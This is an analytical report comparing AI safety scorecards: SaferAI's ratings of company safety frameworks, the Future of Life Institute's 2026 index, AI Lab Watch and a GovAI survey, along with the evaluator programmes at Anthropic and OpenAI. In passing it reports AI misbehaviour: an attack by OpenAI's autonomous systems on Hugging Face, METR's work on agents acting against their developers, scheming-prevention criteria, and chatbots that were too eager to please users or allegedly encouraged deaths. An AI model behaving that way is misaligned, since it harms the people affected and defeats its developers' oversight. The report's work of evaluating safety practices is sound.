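*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains SaferAI's method and applies it to the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. The researchers adapted their criteria from risk management in other high-risk industries, such as nuclear power and aviation. Because those industries took decades to develop their practices, the researchers call the criteria an aspirational benchmark, and low scores were unsurprising.

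The method works like a tree. The overall score has four branches, each worth a quarter:

- risk identification, or working out what could go wrong;
- risk analysis and evaluation, or deciding how much risk is acceptable and which measurements would show that a model is near the limit;
- risk treatment, which includes security, safeguards and monitoring;
- risk governance, or who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who checks the results.

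The branches divide into groups and then into 65 criteria, with a weight at every level. SaferAI scores a framework on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% only if it meets the highest possible standard. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may".

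A sheet of SaferAI's 2025 scores, published by the Future of Life Institute, shows how this worked for Anthropic. One group of criteria is about known risks. Anthropic got 50% for covering the risks that researchers have described and 10% for justifying the ones it left out. The two criteria have equal weight, so the group's score is:

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%

That group makes up 40% of the risk identification branch. Another 40% is for risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a harm could happen, and Anthropic scored 41% there. The remaining 20% is for searching for risks that nobody has thought of yet, where it scored zero. The branch therefore comes to:

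0.4 × 30% + 0.4 × 41% + 0.2 × 0% = 28%

Because the branch is a quarter of the total, it added about 7 points to Anthropic's overall score. Justifying exclusions counts for half of 40% of the branch, or 5% of the total. If Anthropic had explained its exclusions well enough to raise its score on that criterion from 10% to 50%, its overall score would have risen by 2 points, with no change to its models or safeguards. In the later paper, Anthropic scored 25% on that criterion, which raised its score for known risks to 38%.

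### xAI's high score for risk tolerance

A company's risk tolerance is the most risk it is willing to accept. SaferAI wants companies to state it as a probability and a severity, for example less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage.

On the Future of Life Institute's 2025 sheet, xAI had the highest score for setting a risk tolerance, at 57%, followed by Meta at 24%, OpenAI at 16%, Anthropic at 7% and Google DeepMind at 3%. xAI scored 90% for describing its tolerance in words, 75% for putting it at least partly into numbers, and 50% for a fully numerical version. Those three criteria average about 72% and count for 80% of the risk-tolerance score. The other 20% is for consulting regulators or the public and for justifying departures from other industries' norms. xAI scored zero on both, so its total was 72% × 0.8, or about 57%.

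Under these criteria, a company gets credit for stating a limit even if the limit is lax or the company doesn't keep to it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could get credit for a capability threshold set so high that it would miss a dangerous model. They also point out that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them.

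Even so, a written limit is useful because outsiders can criticise a company for breaking it, which they can't do if the company promises only to avoid "severe" harm.

In the later paper, xAI's score for risk tolerance fell to 13%, behind Meta and OpenAI. Two changes may have contributed. In the 2025 sheet, SaferAI rated companies on whether they had defined their tolerance for most risks, but in the paper the criterion covers all risks, and xAI had not set a tolerance for loss of control. xAI had also replaced its February 2025 draft framework in August with a final version that removed some specific thresholds and often used "may" where the draft had used "would". For misuse, the final version still gave figures of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. SaferAI gave xAI 50% for that description and nothing on the two criteria that require probabilities.

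### SaferAI's results for twelve companies

These are the scores from the paper's 2026 revision, in percent:

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 49 | 41 | 21 | 26 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 35 | 38 | 28 | 32 |
| G42 | 24 | 38 | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| Meta | 21 | 15 | 20 | 27 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 11 | 27 | 21 | 22 |
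| Microsoft | 18 | 24 | 28 | 13 | 7 |
| Amazon | 18 | 22 | 23 | 16 | 11 |
| xAI | 16 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 22 |
| NVIDIA | 16 | 23 | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Magic | 11 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 12 |
| Naver | 10 | 17 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Cohere | 8 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

The median score was 18%, and no company reached 50% on any branch. Eight of the twelve got zero for searching for unknown risks, and the other four got no more than 10%. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators report without interference. The companies did better at explaining how they decide whether to release a model, and six got 75% for that.

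A company with a low overall score can still do well on individual practices. Cohere came last overall but had the highest score for concentrating on the most likely and most severe risks. Naver, which came second to last, tied with OpenAI for the highest score on board oversight.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is also sensitive to the weights. OpenAI scored higher on risk identification and on analysis and evaluation, and Anthropic's largest advantage was in governance. If governance were weighted at just under a fifth instead of a quarter, with the other three branches sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would rank first. Anthropic's lead in AI Lab Watch was much less sensitive to the weights.

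Meta scored a point higher than DeepMind, although AI Lab Watch and the institute's index both put DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to their decision to score only frameworks, which gave DeepMind no credit for its safety research and model cards. Meta's framework describes specific threat scenarios and how the company would monitor a released model, while DeepMind's relies more on wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The ranking is therefore evidence that Meta had a slightly better written policy by SaferAI's standards, but not that Meta was the safer company.

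SaferAI's scores are also out of date for at least one company. SaferAI assessed the framework Anthropic published in May 2025, not the February 2026 version, which dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause unilaterally. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

### How the institute's panel grades companies

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

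- risk assessment (6 indicators), including dangerous capability evaluations and outside testing;
- current harms (9), including safety benchmarks, privacy and military use;
- safety frameworks (4);
- existential safety (4), meaning plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities;
- governance and accountability (4), mostly about whistleblowing;
- information sharing (10), including voluntary commitments and lobbying.

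The institute chose the nine companies mainly by how good their models were, but it also wanted at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff sorted the evidence into grading sheets and gave them to seven experts on 3 June. The panel included Stuart Russell, several other machine learning professors, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode.

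Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They used grading sheets with absolute standards, so that a company would not get a good mark just for being better than its rivals. Within a domain, each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain. It then averaged the six domain scores, giving each equal weight.

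| Company | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
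| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D− | No |

Existential safety has the worst marks, with six Fs and nothing above a D+. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Those three scored higher than the rest only because they had done more relevant research and supported outside researchers more. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing existential risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

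Averaging the domains equally gives an indicator less weight when its domain contains more of them. If a reviewer treats all the indicators in a domain alike, each of the four on existential safety is worth about 4.2% of the overall grade, and each of the ten on information sharing about 1.7%. A company's strategy for surviving superintelligence therefore counts for two and a half times as much as whether it signed a particular voluntary code, though many readers would want a much larger difference.

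### Recalculating Anthropic's grade

Anthropic's overall score doesn't match its published letters. On the institute's scale, a C+ is worth 2.3, a B− 2.7, a D+ 1.3, a B 3.0 and a B+ 3.3. In the order of the table, the average is:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66. The difference arises because the institute calculates the overall score from unrounded domain averages but publishes only letters for the domains. An average of 2.6, for example, would appear as a C+, just like an average of 2.3. All nine companies have higher overall scores than their domain letters would give, which suggests that the institute always rounds domain averages down.

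Rounding down also explains the overall grades in the report's table. Anthropic gets a C+ for a score of 2.66, which is much closer to a B−, and OpenAI gets a C for 2.28, which is just short of a C+. The report's text lists OpenAI's grade as a C+, but the C is probably the intended grade, since it fits the rule and the table shows a drop from the C+ OpenAI received in December 2025.

The choice of rounding affects one of the index's headline findings. The Future of Life Institute reported that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. If it had rounded to the nearest grade instead, xAI and DeepSeek would have received a D−, and only Mistral would have failed. The scores are therefore more informative than the list of companies that failed.

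The weights matter too. Someone who cares most about extreme risks might give existential safety half the total and divide the other half equally among the remaining domains. Those five letters average 2.8 for Anthropic, so its grade would be:

0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 2.05

This is roughly a C, half a point lower than the 2.55 from equal weights. The same change would lower OpenAI from 2.10 to 1.78 and DeepMind from 1.95 to 1.57, so the top three would stay in the same order.

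Anthropic has the highest or joint-highest published letter grade in every domain, so no set of domain weights could put another company ahead of it on those letters. The institute says OpenAI was slightly better on risk assessment, but both companies got a C+ there. Anthropic's first place is much more secure than its overall grade, because the grade depends heavily on how much existential safety should count.

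### Whether outsiders can reproduce the ratings

SaferAI's ratings are much easier to check. Stelling and colleagues published every criterion, weight and score, along with more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, with quotations from the frameworks. A company that thinks it deserved 50% on a criterion instead of 25% can look up the explanation and dispute it.

This openness also lets readers find mistakes. The published weights for the three criteria on measures against loss of control are 40%, 40% and 20%, but all twelve companies' scores fit weights of 30%, 40% and 20%, which add up to only 90%. Anthropic got 14% for the group, when the published weights would give it 16%. Correcting this would change no company's overall score by more than about a tenth of a point. The text also says that nine companies scored zero for internal audit, but it names only seven, and the table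 shows seven.

SaferAI's arithmetic is reproducible, but the scores it uses are still subjective judgements. One researcher scored three of the branches, another scored governance, and two colleagues then reviewed all the scores. The review is a useful check on consistency, but the first score may influence a reviewer who sees it. Having two people score separately would better show how often they disagree. Small disagreements matter because the scale jumps from 25% to 50%. On a criterion worth 5% of the total, that step changes the overall score by 1.25 points, more than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. SaferAI says that reasonable evaluators might disagree about ambiguous passages, and that it published its reasons so readers could reach their own conclusions.

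The institute publishes its evidence and some of the reviewers' comments, but keeps their individual grades confidential. Outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers mostly agreed on a C or whether some gave an A and others an F, or how much weight anyone gave to an indicator. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about powerful companies, but the institute could publish the range of grades for each domain without revealing who gave which grade.

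Reviewers' discretion matters most when they have strong views on unsettled questions. One reviewer argued that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, was inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Alignment was also judged inadequate, since some of the worst harms so far came from models that were arguably too eager to please their users. Other experts might have given Anthropic a higher mark for the same research.

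Discretion also has advantages. A checklist that gives points for a whistleblowing policy will give them even if the company punishes people who use it, but a reviewer can consider both facts. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges an "inherent tension" between letting experts use their judgement and keeping the grades consistent. It also says that panelists' backgrounds inevitably influence their grades.

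Changes between editions are even harder to interpret, because the July 2026 index added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and Trager joined the panel. The institute kept the other 35 indicators, so large changes in a grade probably reflect changes in the company's practices. But a small fall, such as OpenAI's from a C+ to a C, could come from the new indicators or the new reviewer even if the company has not become less careful.

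### Reliance on what companies disclose

SaferAI based its first ratings, in October 2024, on all of the companies' public documents. It later used only their frameworks, partly because large companies publish more and partly because a research paper may describe something the company did only once. This makes the comparison fairer, but the scores then depend entirely on what each company chose to write in one document.

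SaferAI gave Amazon 74% for its security measures, which Amazon described in nearly three pages that named its encryption standards. It gave xAI zero because xAI said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". These scores are weak evidence that Amazon has better security than xAI, though it may well have. AI Lab Watch had a similar problem with security.

Stelling and colleagues reply that companies ought to document these practices, so a low score probably means that the framework as written describes inadequate risk management. They accept that a company might do better or worse in private, and say that outsiders need independent audits to find out. They also concede that detailed commitments can create legal liability. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might recommend the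 vague wording that SaferAI penalises. SaferAI considers this liability part of the accountability that frameworks should provide. That is reasonable, but a company that takes its promises seriously may make vaguer ones and score lower as a result.

On 24 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta or xAI. One explanation SaferAI considers is that companies with less advanced models can make more ambitious promises because they are under less pressure to carry them out.

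The institute uses a wider range of evidence, including news reports and its company survey. It still has to assume that official company statements are true, and it admits that it can't always tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. The five companies that answered its survey took the top five places, and the four that didn't took the bottom four. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or the companies that answered may have earned credit for practices that the others also had but never described. Both explanations are probably partly right, since not answering the survey is unlikely to be the only reason Mistral scored 0.33.

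The institute tried to reduce one form of this bias by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain, because Chinese companies work under different laws and are less used to publishing their own safety policies. The reviewers then criticised Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud for relying on regulation instead of leading on safety themselves.

### How far the ratings depend on each other

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute did not produce their ratings separately, so agreement between them is not good evidence that the ratings are right. The institute uses SaferAI's four branches as its four indicators for safety frameworks, and SaferAI also gave the institute the evidence behind its own scores. The institute's panel did its own grading, so the results could have differed, but both started from the same idea of what a good framework contains. If SaferAI's criteria omit something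 important, the institute's panel could easily miss it too.

Both ratings put Anthropic's framework first and OpenAI's second, although the panel reviewed newer versions. SaferAI scored Anthropic's framework at 34%, while the panel gave Anthropic a B−, usually around 80% in an American school. SaferAI compares companies with mature practice in other industries, and the panel seems to have expected less. A reader therefore can't convert one rating into the other, even where both use the same headings.

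The institute also uses safety benchmarks from Stanford and the Center for AI Safety, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative helped it assess whistleblowing policies. Using outside work saves effort and brings in specialists, but the ratings repeat any mistakes those groups made.

SaferAI discloses a conflict of interest. It helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. G42 scored 90% both for external audits and for having a management risk committee. Ten of the other eleven companies scored 10% or less for the committee. SaferAI may have given G42 good advice, but a company has an advantage when it gets help from the organization that wrote the criteria, so outsiders should check G42's scores more carefully than the others.

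### The institute's position as a campaigner

Low grades support the Future of Life Institute's case for stronger limits on advanced AI. Its main defence against charges of bias is that independent experts do the grading, and it says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But the institute also chose the indicators and prepared the evidence, and some panelists are campaigners themselves. The institute quotes one of them, David Krueger, on the index's web page calling companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Reviewers with strong opinions can still be right, but a panel chosen by an industry group might have graded more generously.

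Two of the indicators are particularly hard to defend. One gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey, which does at least make them more transparent. The other gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Endorsing the statement is a political position, and a company could run excellent tests and protect its models well while disagreeing with it.

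Answering the survey probably has little effect on most of the ranking. If a reviewer gave all ten information-sharing indicators equal weight, moving from an F to an A on one of them would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score. That is too little to close the 0.38 gap between OpenAI and Anthropic or the 0.22 gap between xAI and Alibaba Cloud. But it may have been enough to put Z.ai in fifth place, 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer the survey.

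## What the lists and scorecards leave out

Readers can easily overlook a criterion that a scorecard leaves out. Authors omit some practices because they lack room or don't think of them, others because outsiders can't check them, and still others because of their own views about which risks matter. Almost none of these documents cover whether a company should go on building more powerful AI, because their authors take for granted that it will.

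### What the 2023 respondents wanted to add

Schuett and colleagues published fifty practices that respondents thought GovAI's survey had missed. The number slightly overstates the gap, because two suggestions about modelling catastrophic risks are nearly identical and another only adds detail to the survey's statement on registering large training runs. Nobody rated the suggestions, and only two, an internal review board and a merge-and-assist clause, came from more than one person, so the list doesn't show what experts as a group want. Schuett and colleagues said the survey's length had limited how many practices they could ask about.

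Later scorecards picked up some of the suggestions.

| Suggestion from 2023 | Coverage in AI Lab Watch (2025) or the Future of Life Institute's index (2026) |
|---|---|
| Protect whistleblowers | Three of the index's 37 indicators |
| Write a plan for what to do with AGI | AI Lab Watch's planning category; the index's indicator on existential safety strategy |
| Set up the company so that it can put public benefit above profit | The index's indicator on company structure |
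| Ask the public how much risk is acceptable | No category or indicator |
| Promise to merge with or assist a rival near AGI | No category or indicator |
| Keep a way to turn back from building AGI | No category or indicator |
| Limit harm to AI systems that may have moral status | No category or indicator |
| Disclose the environmental costs of AI | No category or indicator |

In 2023, one respondent suggested whistleblower protection. In the institute's 2026 company survey, nearly half of the questions were about it. This makes sense because employees can see much that outsiders can't.

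A merge-and-assist clause is a promise to stop competing with a rival that gets close to AGI first and to help it instead. It is meant to prevent a last-minute race in which both companies cut corners on safety. A company would have to judge whether the rival was really close and careful enough to deserve help, and it would have a strong incentive to decide that the rival wasn't. Participants in GovAI's workshop mentioned antitrust law as another obstacle to cooperation between labs. Until a rival gets close, graders can assess only the wording of the promise.

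Two respondents suggested public participation, such as citizens' assemblies to discuss how much risk is acceptable. The nearest statement in the survey was that before deploying a powerful model, labs should notify the people it will harm. That statement averaged only 0.9, and notifying people involves them much less than asking them would. SaferAI gives companies a little credit for consulting the public or regulators about risk tolerance.

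Another suggestion was that labs should keep a viable way to turn back from AGI, such as building narrower models, in case nobody can build AGI safely. A company whose staff, computing power and income depend on ever more general models would find it very hard to stop, even if its leaders wanted to. None of the fifty statements covers preparing for such a stop.

The last of these gaps concerns the moral status of AI systems, meaning whether what happens to them matters for their own sake, as most people think it does for animals that can suffer. One respondent wanted labs to limit the harm they might do if their systems turn out to be sentient. Sam Bowman included early work on this in his 2024 checklist, but the index has no indicator for it. The index's evidence on Anthropic mentions that the company's published guidelines for its model Claude describe Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain,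 but the index credits Anthropic for publishing the guidelines, regardless of what it does about the uncertainty. Companies would be hard to grade on this because nobody knows what good treatment of an AI system would involve.

### What outsiders cannot see

Six of the survey's fifty statements were about information security, and their averages ranged from 1.4 to 1.7. Respondents could support these practices without knowing whether any company followed them, but graders need to know. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

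The institute looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This is a poor substitute, since a company can test carefully whether its model helps hackers and still leave the weights easy to steal. The index also considers security when it reviews companies' safety frameworks, and reviewers praised Google DeepMind for matching its security levels to RAND's scale. That praise is for a written framework and doesn't show how well DeepMind protects its computers.

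Safety culture, which includes whether staff report problems and whether managers listen, is even harder to assess. The institute concedes that it may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on practices it can document. The closest indicator covers companies' records with whistleblowers, but the evidence for it depends heavily on disputes becoming public. Reviewers thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no reported cases of retaliation. Some reviewers noted the clean record, while others found little to evaluate. A company may have no public critics because it treats staff who raise concerns well, or because they are afraid to speak.

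A scorecard that relies on public evidence rewards disclosure over conduct. Suppose one company follows six of ten good practices and publishes evidence of all six, while another follows nine and publishes evidence of five. The first company will score higher, although the second is more careful.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises from 2023 and treated missing evidence as failure. Anthropic got no credit for sharing information with other companies because the researchers found no evidence of it. Apple had said it intended to label AI-generated images, but failed because it hadn't shown that it was doing so. The average score was 54% overall and only 17% for protecting model weights, on which 11 companies got zero. Some of the 11 may well have had bad security, but others may have got zero because they said little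 about their security, as a security team might advise.

Disclosure arguably still deserves some credit. Stein-Perlman wrote in an AI Lab Watch post that a lab should generally announce its good actions and, where relevant, demonstrate them. He thought this would draw attention to those actions and make the lab more likely to carry them out. Rivals can also copy a safeguard more easily if they know about it.

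But candour can also count against a company. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its external testing related to internal deployment, and it said that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then advised OpenAI to assess these risks before broad internal use. It gave no other company this advice, though some may have the same practice as OpenAI. A company that wants a good grade is therefore safest publishing only its strengths.

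### How views of risk shape the criteria

Even where evidence is plentiful, authors choose what to look for. The table compares how three of the main documents cover four subjects. The percentages for the index are based on the assumption that reviewers weight all the indicators in a domain equally.

| Subject | GovAI survey, 2023 | AI Lab Watch, 2025 | Future of Life Institute index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
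| Loss of control | Several statements, including on alignment and containing dangerous models | 21% for preventing scheming, plus parts of other categories | Most of the existential safety domain, which is a sixth of the grade |
| Present harms | General statements on monitoring and incident reports | No category | Most of the current harms domain, also a sixth of the grade |
| Military use | None | No category | One indicator, about 1.9% |
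| Lobbying | None | No category, though Stein-Perlman wrote about it separately | One indicator, about 1.7% |

AI Lab Watch has the narrowest focus, because Stein-Perlman worries mainly about existential catastrophe. A parent whose child uses a chatbot would probably find it nearly useless. Someone who shares Stein-Perlman's worry may think the index gives far too much weight to watermarks and privacy settings.

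The survey's omission of military use is easier to understand. In spring 2023, OpenAI's usage policy still prohibited it, and Google still had a principle against building weapons. OpenAI dropped its prohibition in January 2024, and Google dropped its principle in February 2025. Stein-Perlman rebuilt his scorecard three months later, so he more likely left out military use because of his focus on extreme risks.

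The Future of Life Institute added military use to the index in 2026, along with an indicator on major safety incidents. By then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had reversed earlier bans on military applications. The institute argued that failures in military systems can kill people, and that defence contracts can encourage companies to put speed ahead of safety. News reports had also linked Claude to a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied Claude's involvement, and the US military was still investigating.

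The institute added the incidents indicator to check what companies say about their own safety. Families had sued OpenAI and Google over deaths they alleged chatbots had encouraged, and xAI's Grok had produced huge numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children.

Adding an indicator doesn't ensure that reviewers apply it equally to every company. The reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, although the institute had given them evidence on all nine companies. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as good conduct. Anthropic refused a Pentagon contract that would have allowed any lawful use of its models, because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A pacifist and a supporter of rearmament could agree on those facts and still give Anthropic very different marks.

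The index still misses many present harms. The institute's examples include weaker independent thinking among users, effects on education, concentration of power and environmental costs. It says these harms are hard to measure or attribute to one company, and that readers should treat benchmark results as a minimum.

None of the lists or scorecards gives lobbying much weight, although Dan Hendrycks thought it distinguished good companies from bad ones better than most criteria. A company can run excellent tests on its own models while trying to defeat a law that would require every company to run them. If the company defeats the law, its lobbying could easily matter more than its tests.

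### Whether the company should build at all

Most of the survey's statements cover what a lab should do before, during or after building a powerful model, not whether it should build one. A company could follow nearly all fifty and still build a model that no company should build.

The statement on pausing is a partial exception, but it doesn't say what labs should do if they can't make the model safe afterwards. Another statement, which averaged 1.4, comes closer. It says labs should publish their views on the risks and benefits of AGI, including how much risk they are willing to take in building it. But it sets no limit on that risk, so a lab could satisfy it by announcing that it accepts a 10% chance of catastrophe.

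The index also tracks who signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which addresses the question more directly. Z.ai's chief executive signed it, but no other company's leaders did. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed. Z.ai still develops advanced models and got an F for existential safety, so the signature shows what its chief executive thinks about superintelligence, but not that the company has changed its plans.

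There are practical reasons to leave out the question of whether companies should build frontier AI at all. Advice to stop is no use to a company that has decided to continue, and a scorecard that failed every developer for building frontier AI would not help anyone choose between them. Some authors also think that a careful company does more good by staying near the frontier than by leaving it to others. That may be right, but it is controversial, and most readers of a scorecard won't realise that the grades depend on setting this dispute aside.

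### Which practice comes first

A company with limited money and staff needs to know which practices to adopt first, and what to do when two of them conflict. The survey's averages are too close together to rank the practices, and AI Lab Watch's weights partly reflect what outsiders can observe. The 2024 survey on effectiveness went further than most by asking experts to choose the ten measures that would work best together.

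The most obvious conflict is between openness and security. In 2023, respondents supported giving independent researchers access to deployed models and letting other labs' researchers examine models before release. They also wanted protection against espionage and, eventually, security as good as an intelligence agency's. Each outsider with deep access is another person a spy could target. Two of the survey's statements on publishing results do address this conflict, by excusing labs from publishing anything that would reveal proprietary information or create significant risks. The exception for proprietary information is broad enough that a company could use it to withhold embarrassing results.

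The index has a similar conflict within a single domain. A company gets credit on the privacy indicator if customers can download the weights of its best model and run it privately. The same release counts against the company on another indicator, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. DeepSeek and Z.ai both release their frontier weights, so each reviewer has to decide how to balance the two effects.

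A general rule would be hard to write because the right answer depends on how dangerous the model is. Publishing a weak model's weights may do little harm, while publishing those of a model that can design weapons could be disastrous. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both written explicit orders of priority for their models to follow when instructions or values conflict. An attempt to write a similar order for the companies themselves would be useful.

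### Whether better scores mean less harm

No study appears to have tested whether companies with better scores cause less harm. This is probably the most important gap, because the main reason to care about a score is that it might indicate how much harm a company causes. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's documented commitments may not reflect its practice, and even a commitment it keeps might not reduce risk.

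The nearest evidence comes from *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analysed 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Harm occurred more often alongside misuse, poor governance or problems with how and where people used a system than alongside defects in the model itself. This gives some support to scorecards that assess governance as well as models, but less to the index's current harms domain, where four of the nine indicators are based on model benchmarks. The study covers only publicly reported incidents, and it doesn't test whether companies with better governance scores had fewer of them.

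The index's evidence on incidents at OpenAI, which came second, includes several deaths that plaintiffs or prosecutors connect to ChatGPT. For Mistral, which came last, the index describes only an attack in which hackers stole the company's code and data. Judging the two companies' safety by these incidents alone would be misleading, because ChatGPT has far more users than Mistral's products, so more can go wrong and more journalists cover it.

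Incidents are hard to count. According to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), recorded AI incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and these figures are severe underestimates. Companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and the law requires them to report only serious cases. California's SB 53, for example, covers loss of control that causes death or injury, but not near misses. If the least open companies also hide the most incidents, they could look safer than they are.

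A fair test of whether the scores predict harm would record them first, then count later incidents relative to how much people used each company's models. It would also exclude the index's incidents indicator, since otherwise a company's past harms would count toward the score meant to predict them. With only nine companies and a few years of ratings, the result would still be weak. Data on lawsuits also could not show whether a high score makes an extinction-level catastrophe less likely, because no such catastrophe has happened.

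### The case for a short list

Authors have good reason not to include everything, because a longer list can produce worse evidence about every item on it. Adding all fifty suggestions would have roughly doubled the length of GovAI's survey, and about 30% of participants in the longer survey on thresholds didn't finish it.

Scorecards have the same problem. SaferAI graded twelve companies on 65 criteria, which required 780 separate judgements on safety frameworks alone. Few company executives will read them all, and even fewer journalists will. Criteria that nobody can measure would also make the totals less reliable, because graders would have to guess, and would probably guess in favour of companies they already liked. The Future of Life Institute says it concentrated on areas where it could identify meaningful differences between companies.

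This is a good reason to leave out safety culture or the moral status of AI systems, provided that the authors say so prominently, but a much weaker reason to leave out whether a company should build AGI at all. A scorecard could include one more line on whether a company has published the conditions under which it would permanently stop trying to build AGI, and anyone could check the answer.

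## Which recommended practices companies have adopted

The clearest change since GovAI's 2023 survey is that outsiders now test the leading companies' models, sometimes while working inside the companies. Legislators have also turned parts of several recommendations into legal duties. Companies have done much less to appoint chief risk officers or set up board risk committees and internal audit teams. A few companies account for most of the progress.

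It's hard to say whether the surveys and checklists had much influence on which practices companies adopted. Some practices are older than the survey, such as outside tests of OpenAI's models, and others followed embarrassing incidents. In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he did so after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had also said it would set up such a programme. The attack and Anthropic's plan explain Altman's promise better than the survey, which was three years old by then.

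### Outside testing and audits

The 2023 survey's popular statement on third-party model audits didn't specify who could publish the results. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said its terms at the time let evaluators publish freely about a model after its release if they had tested the released version. They needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything from the testing period before release, and OpenAI had the final say on what went into its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. A company could therefore follow the 2023 statement and still keep an unwelcome result private.

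In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further by giving METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR was assessing the risk that AI agents used inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. It reported that, apart from the exceptions it marked, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The pilot lasted a month and covered only this kind of risk, and the other five companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index did not take part.

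Audits of how a company manages risk are rarer than tests of its models. The closest examples are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers the February report, the reviewers saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of their questions. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits, but in July 2026 it was still advising Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and Meta to create a way to audit its safety framework.

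### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have since invited evaluators to work on their premises, which goes beyond the 2023 survey's recommendations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to this in a September 2026 essay. He wanted the evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess how the company trains models (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

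Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Sizov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

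OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
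| Access | Internal tools, roughly matching those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts |
| What the company can remove from reports | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
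| What the evaluator can say about removals | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

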